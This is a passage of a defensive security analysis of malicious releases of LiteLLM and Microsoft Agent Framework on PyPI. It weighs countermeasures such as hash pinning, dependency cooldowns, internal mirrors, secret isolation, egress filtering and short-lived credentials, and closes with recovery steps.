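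Pinning Trivy might also have protected LiteLLM itself. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* adds that the scanning job did not check a hash either. If the malicious scanner arrived through that job, a pinned version would have stopped the attackers from stealing LiteLLM's token.

### Lock files in the November attack

A lock file makes the installer use an existing version of a package, even if an attacker who controls the publisher account has added a new one. IT-Administrator claims that lock files would not have protected users of Microsoft Agent Framework, because both malicious releases came from the genuine publisher, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

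If the shop with the customer-support agent had locked version 1.26.0 and its hash on 16 November, a build on the evening of the 17th would have requested 1.26.0 again instead of 1.26.1. If the attacker had substituted another file for 1.26.0, the hash would not have matched and the installation would have stopped.

Checking the hash is also safer than checking only the version number because a release can include several files for different systems, and its owner can add more later. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, but version 1.26.0 was only five days old, so this rule would have allowed the attacker to add a malicious file to it. The attacker did not try this, but an installer that checked only the version number might have chosen such a file.

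IT-Administrator's claim is wrong for an existing lock file that the build used. It would hold if the lock file was created or refreshed while a malicious release was available, because the file would have recorded the bad version with a correct hash, and later builds could have installed that version from a saved copy. A project's lock file also doesn't cover tools that a developer installs separately, such as the Cursor plugin through which McMahon received LiteLLM.

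### Waiting before accepting a new release

A waiting period, or "dependency cooldown", makes the installer ignore releases younger than a minimum age, such as PyPI's example of three days. The Python installer uv already had this option in April, and PyPI expected pip to accept a relative period from version 26.1. The JavaScript installer pnpm has had the option since September 2025.

Waiting a few hours before installing new releases would have been enough in the cases with exact times. The longest exposure in PyPI's report was telnyx's, at 3 hours and 42 minutes, and the LiteLLM and Microsoft releases were all available for less time. Frequent builds could still have installed them. A project that runs an unpinned build every 72 minutes has about a 54% chance of running one during the 39 minutes the Microsoft releases were available. In March, it would have run at least two in the two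 and a half hours before quarantine.

The setting has to reach every machine, as OpenAI found in the TanStack attack. PyPI recommends configuring it for the whole machine rather than per project. It also covers only the installer that uses it. A wait in pip would not have protected someone who pulled LiteLLM's "latest" Docker image in October, or a build that installed Trivy from a Linux package repository.

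Critics object that a waiting period only works if somebody else finds the malware first. Willison calls it probably the best current defence, but acknowledges that it depends on hoping this will happen. In March, much of the detection came from users, who sent PyPI 13 reports. If everyone had waited three days, there would have been no early users to notice the malware.

But security companies also scan new releases automatically, without waiting. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several spotted the October release within six minutes. Endor Labs was even faster in November. The objection is therefore strongest for malware that scanners can't recognise, where a delay may only postpone the infection.

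Malware can also stay available after it is found. The October release stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half after scanners spotted it. PyPI now gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers and can quarantine a project automatically, but quarantining telnyx still took nearly two hours from the first report. The Microsoft releases disappeared much faster. Until removal is consistently quick, a waiting period protects users from malware that has been found but not yet quarantined.

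A more practical objection is that waiting periods delay security fixes, which model gateways need quickly. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes two flaws that the security company Check Point found. One let any gateway user, even one with read-only access, take over the gateway's administration. The other let a user redirect the gateway's requests to an outside server and capture the provider keys. Three extra days with either flaw could do more harm than the waiting period prevents.

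Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose dependency updates, skip the wait by default for security updates, according to PyPI. These updates normally start from a published advisory, so an attacker can't skip the wait just by calling a malicious release a security fix. Users can also set the wait to zero for a single installation.

That exception may not help if the fix isn't public yet. LiteLLM (2026) plans to distribute fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them, because attackers with AI agents can work out how to exploit a flaw from its patch. Users of the public version will have to wait for those fixes whether or not they have set a waiting period. LiteLLM also says the October attack did not affect enterprise customers using the private registry.

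### An internal mirror

A company can have all its machines install packages from an internal mirror instead of the public registry. Eric Paulsen of Coder recommends including only approved versions in the mirror. The company can then apply a waiting period, a malware scan and human approval in one place, rather than rely on each laptop's settings.

The cost is staff time and slower access to new packages. If the mirror copies every new release automatically, it provides no protection.

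StepSecurity, which sells a registry that screens packages, describes an incident in which 15 systems installed a package that was about an hour old. A package that new has no download history or scan result, so a screening registry has little basis for approving it. StepSecurity concedes that screening by reputation would not have helped a scanner whose job is to install unknown packages. That kind of scanner needs to run on a machine that holds no useful secrets.

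### Keeping secrets out of reach

Deleting a runner after each job prevents the malware from collecting secrets again the next day, though the attacker keeps whatever the malware has already sent. Fresh runners are slower, so many teams use a shared cache like the one TanStack's attacker poisoned. A release job therefore needs to avoid files saved by less trusted jobs, even if its own machine is new.

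Separating secrets would have limited what the malware could steal while it ran. After March, Dholakia and Jaff planned to split LiteLLM's shared build into isolated environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. If the scan had run without the publishing token, a malicious Trivy could not have copied the token from the scan's environment. On GitHub, secrets have to be separated by job, because separating them by step within a job did not protect them from the malicious Trivy action.

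A secret in the right place can still have too many permissions. The Vanguard USA reports that LiteLLM's experimental agent platform used an organisation owner's token to open pull requests. A service account limited to that task would have given the October attacker much less access. A Tenable report cited by Socket found that 52% of non-human identities, such as accounts for programs, had critical excessive permissions.

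Identity tokens need similar limits. The shop could configure Azure to accept a token only if it comes from the shop's own repository and a protected release environment. If a cloud account accepts tokens signed by GitHub without requiring a specific organisation or repository, it might also accept a token from a stranger's workflow.

Narrow conditions take more maintenance, because renaming a repository or environment can break a deployment. They also can't distinguish between programs in the same job, so the job that exchanges the token should install as few outside packages as possible, and its cloud roles should cover only the deployment.

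### Blocking the way out

Restricting outbound connections to an approved list can stop the theft even after malicious code has run. The November malware was especially vulnerable to this defence because, as Read found, it relied on a single webhook.site address.

In September 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had told organisations to block webhook.site after malware in npm packages used it. A company that had followed this advice on its build runners would have kept its secrets in November without maintaining a full list of approved addresses. The advice would not have stopped either LiteLLM attack, because those attackers used addresses that resembled LiteLLM's own.

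The broader approach takes more work because builds download files from many places, and a missing entry on the list can stop a release. Attackers can also use an approved service. The Shai-Hulud 2 malware uploaded stolen data to public repositories on GitHub, which most builds on GitHub need to reach.

Paulsen combines a filter with an approved mirror, disposable runners and credentials that expire within an hour. He says a compromised package would then have "very little to steal and nowhere to send it". This describes the November malware's position well but is a bit optimistic in general, because code inside a deployed service could still misuse the service's normal access to customer data without sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

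### Reducing what a stolen key is worth

Short-lived credentials help if they expire before the thief uses them. In October, according to Help Net Security, the attacker began testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after the theft and checked whether the credentials gave access to AI models. Credentials that lasted an hour would have expired by then. A faster attacker could still use them, and malware that stayed on the machine could request new ones.

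Okta, which sells a service for this, recommends tying a token to a private key held by the program that received it, so that someone who copies only the token can't use it elsewhere. This doesn't help if the malware also steals the private key or sends requests from the same machine. It also works only where the model provider or business application supports it.

Socket recommends issuing a temporary credential for each task and revoking it afterwards, but adoption appears limited. Socket says most frameworks for coordinating agents don't support this practice natively. It also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 professionals, in which only 18% were confident that their access systems could manage agents' identities effectively.

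Where a provider offers only long-lived keys, a company can give each project its own. A thief who steals one key then gets access to only that project, and the owner can revoke the key without breaking the other projects. Separate keys also make misuse easier to trace. The benefit disappears if a developer keeps all the keys in one folder on a laptop.

A spending cap limits the bill, but not the theft of conversations or cloud data. It can also stop the service when traffic increases for legitimate reasons. The provider and the gateway should both enforce a cap, because a gateway's record of spending can fail. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* describes a routine LiteLLM update that turned off the company's customer billing for six and a half days in June, while its model providers continued to charge it. FutureSearch had many alerts for unusually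 high spending but none for spending that dropped to zero. This was a billing fault, not an attack, but a cap that relied on the same record might also have failed.

### Whether a gateway helps or hurts

A gateway's virtual keys make these limits easier to apply, but the gateway also puts the provider keys in one place. The October attack supports this objection more strongly than the March attack did. The Vanguard USA reports Wiz's finding that the October malware queried the gateway's table of stored provider credentials. Tech Trenches quotes LiteLLM's conclusion that the attacker wanted "upstream inference API tokens". The code shows what the attacker was looking for, but Socket's researchers caution that it doesn't prove the attack succeeded at any particular company.

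The trade-off depends on how often malicious code reaches the gateway compared with the agents. One gateway is easier to guard than ten agents because it changes less often and needs fewer packages. But the LiteLLM gateway has had malicious releases twice in a year.

A company therefore benefits from a gateway if it protects the gateway better than it protects its agents. It can pin the gateway's container image by hash, run the gateway apart from development work and set caps with the providers. It can also run separate gateways for unrelated products, so that no gateway holds all the keys. A team that automatically installs the newest gateway image may be worse off than it was without a gateway.

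### The controls against the three attacks

In the table, a publishing control "would have prevented" an attack if it would have kept the malicious release off the registry. Any other control "would have prevented" the attack for an organisation if it would have stopped all of that organisation's secrets from reaching the attacker. All entries assume that the control was in place before the attack and that nobody bypassed it.

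| Control | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Microsoft, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing, old tokens deleted | Would have prevented the direct upload | No effect; already in use | Unknown, because nobody has identified the credential |
| Human approval of releases | No effect on a direct upload | No effect as configured; unknown with the laptop rule | Unknown |
| Provenance records | No effect, because earlier releases had none | Would have limited the attack if users compared the image's source repository | Unknown |
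| Pinning with hashes | Would have prevented | Would have prevented, if Docker images were pinned too | Would have prevented |
| Internal mirror with manual approval | Would have prevented | Would have prevented, if it covered Docker images | Would have prevented |
| Three-day waiting period | Would have prevented | Would have prevented PyPI installs; no effect on Docker images | Would have prevented |
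| Runners deleted after each job | Would have limited, by removing the backdoor | Would have limited, by removing the malware | Would have limited, by ending repeated collection |
| Secrets only in the job that needs them | Would have limited | Would have limited | Would have limited |
| Narrow trust conditions | No effect on the stored secrets it took | Unknown | Would have limited use of the GitHub tokens |
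| Approved outbound connections only | Would have prevented the theft | Would have prevented the theft | Would have prevented the theft |
| Short-lived model credentials | Would have limited | Would have limited | Would have limited |
| Separate keys per project | Would have limited, except in a shared gateway | Would have limited, except in a shared gateway | Would have limited |
| Spending caps | Would have limited the bill | Would have limited the bill | Would have limited the bill |

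The installation controls have the strongest results, which hold whether or not Microsoft explains how the attacker gained access. Of these controls, a waiting period probably takes the least effort for a small team, while lock files also protect against malware that is found only after the waiting period ends. The outbound filter looks just as strong in the table, but its success depends more on which address the attacker chooses.

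### Recovering after an infection

Reverting to a clean version does not recover stolen secrets, as TechRadar stresses. The order of the remaining steps matters because careless cleanup can run the malware again or expose the new keys.

1. **Isolate the machine.** StepSecurity's advice is to do this for affected computers and runners before running Python or pip again. Stop scheduled builds too, since they may start Python automatically.
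2. **Look for the malware without starting Python.** A search of the file system can find the malicious startup files. The absence of known file names doesn't prove that a machine is clean.
3. **Rebuild from a clean base.** Remove the malicious release from caches, mirrors and container images, or the rebuilt machine may install it again. Pin the last safe version.
4. **Revoke sessions and tokens.** End active logins and cancel access tokens where the service allows it. Some cloud tokens remain valid until they expire, so it may be necessary to remove their roles as well.
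5. **Replace the stored secrets.** Include model keys, database passwords and publishing tokens. Create them on a clean machine and put them only on rebuilt ones.
6. **Review trust settings and logs.** Check managed identities, federated credentials and role assignments for changes, and look for unfamiliar logins, new accounts and unexpected releases.

Some published advice gets the second step wrong. ENTER.CO tells readers to check their version with "pip show agent-framework", but pip is a Python program, so the command can run the malware. IT-Administrator also suggests a "pip show" command for the October attack, although the same article warns people not to run pip first.

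Someone with access to an unaffected machine can revoke credentials before the rebuild is finished. After the October attack, a company had perhaps four and a half hours before the attacker began testing its AWS credentials, and a complete rebuild could easily take longer.

If the company needs to know what it lost, it should copy the disk before wiping the machine. Build logs also help, and ENTER.CO recommends reviewing those from 17 and 18 November for the Microsoft attack. The company should keep copies of the logs where a stolen developer account can't change them. In October, the attacker used one of LiteLLM's own accounts to delete the workflow records, which left investigators with less evidence.

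Finally, someone should test that each old credential has stopped working. Both the March attack on Trivy and the October attack on LiteLLM relied on credentials that the team had failed to revoke.
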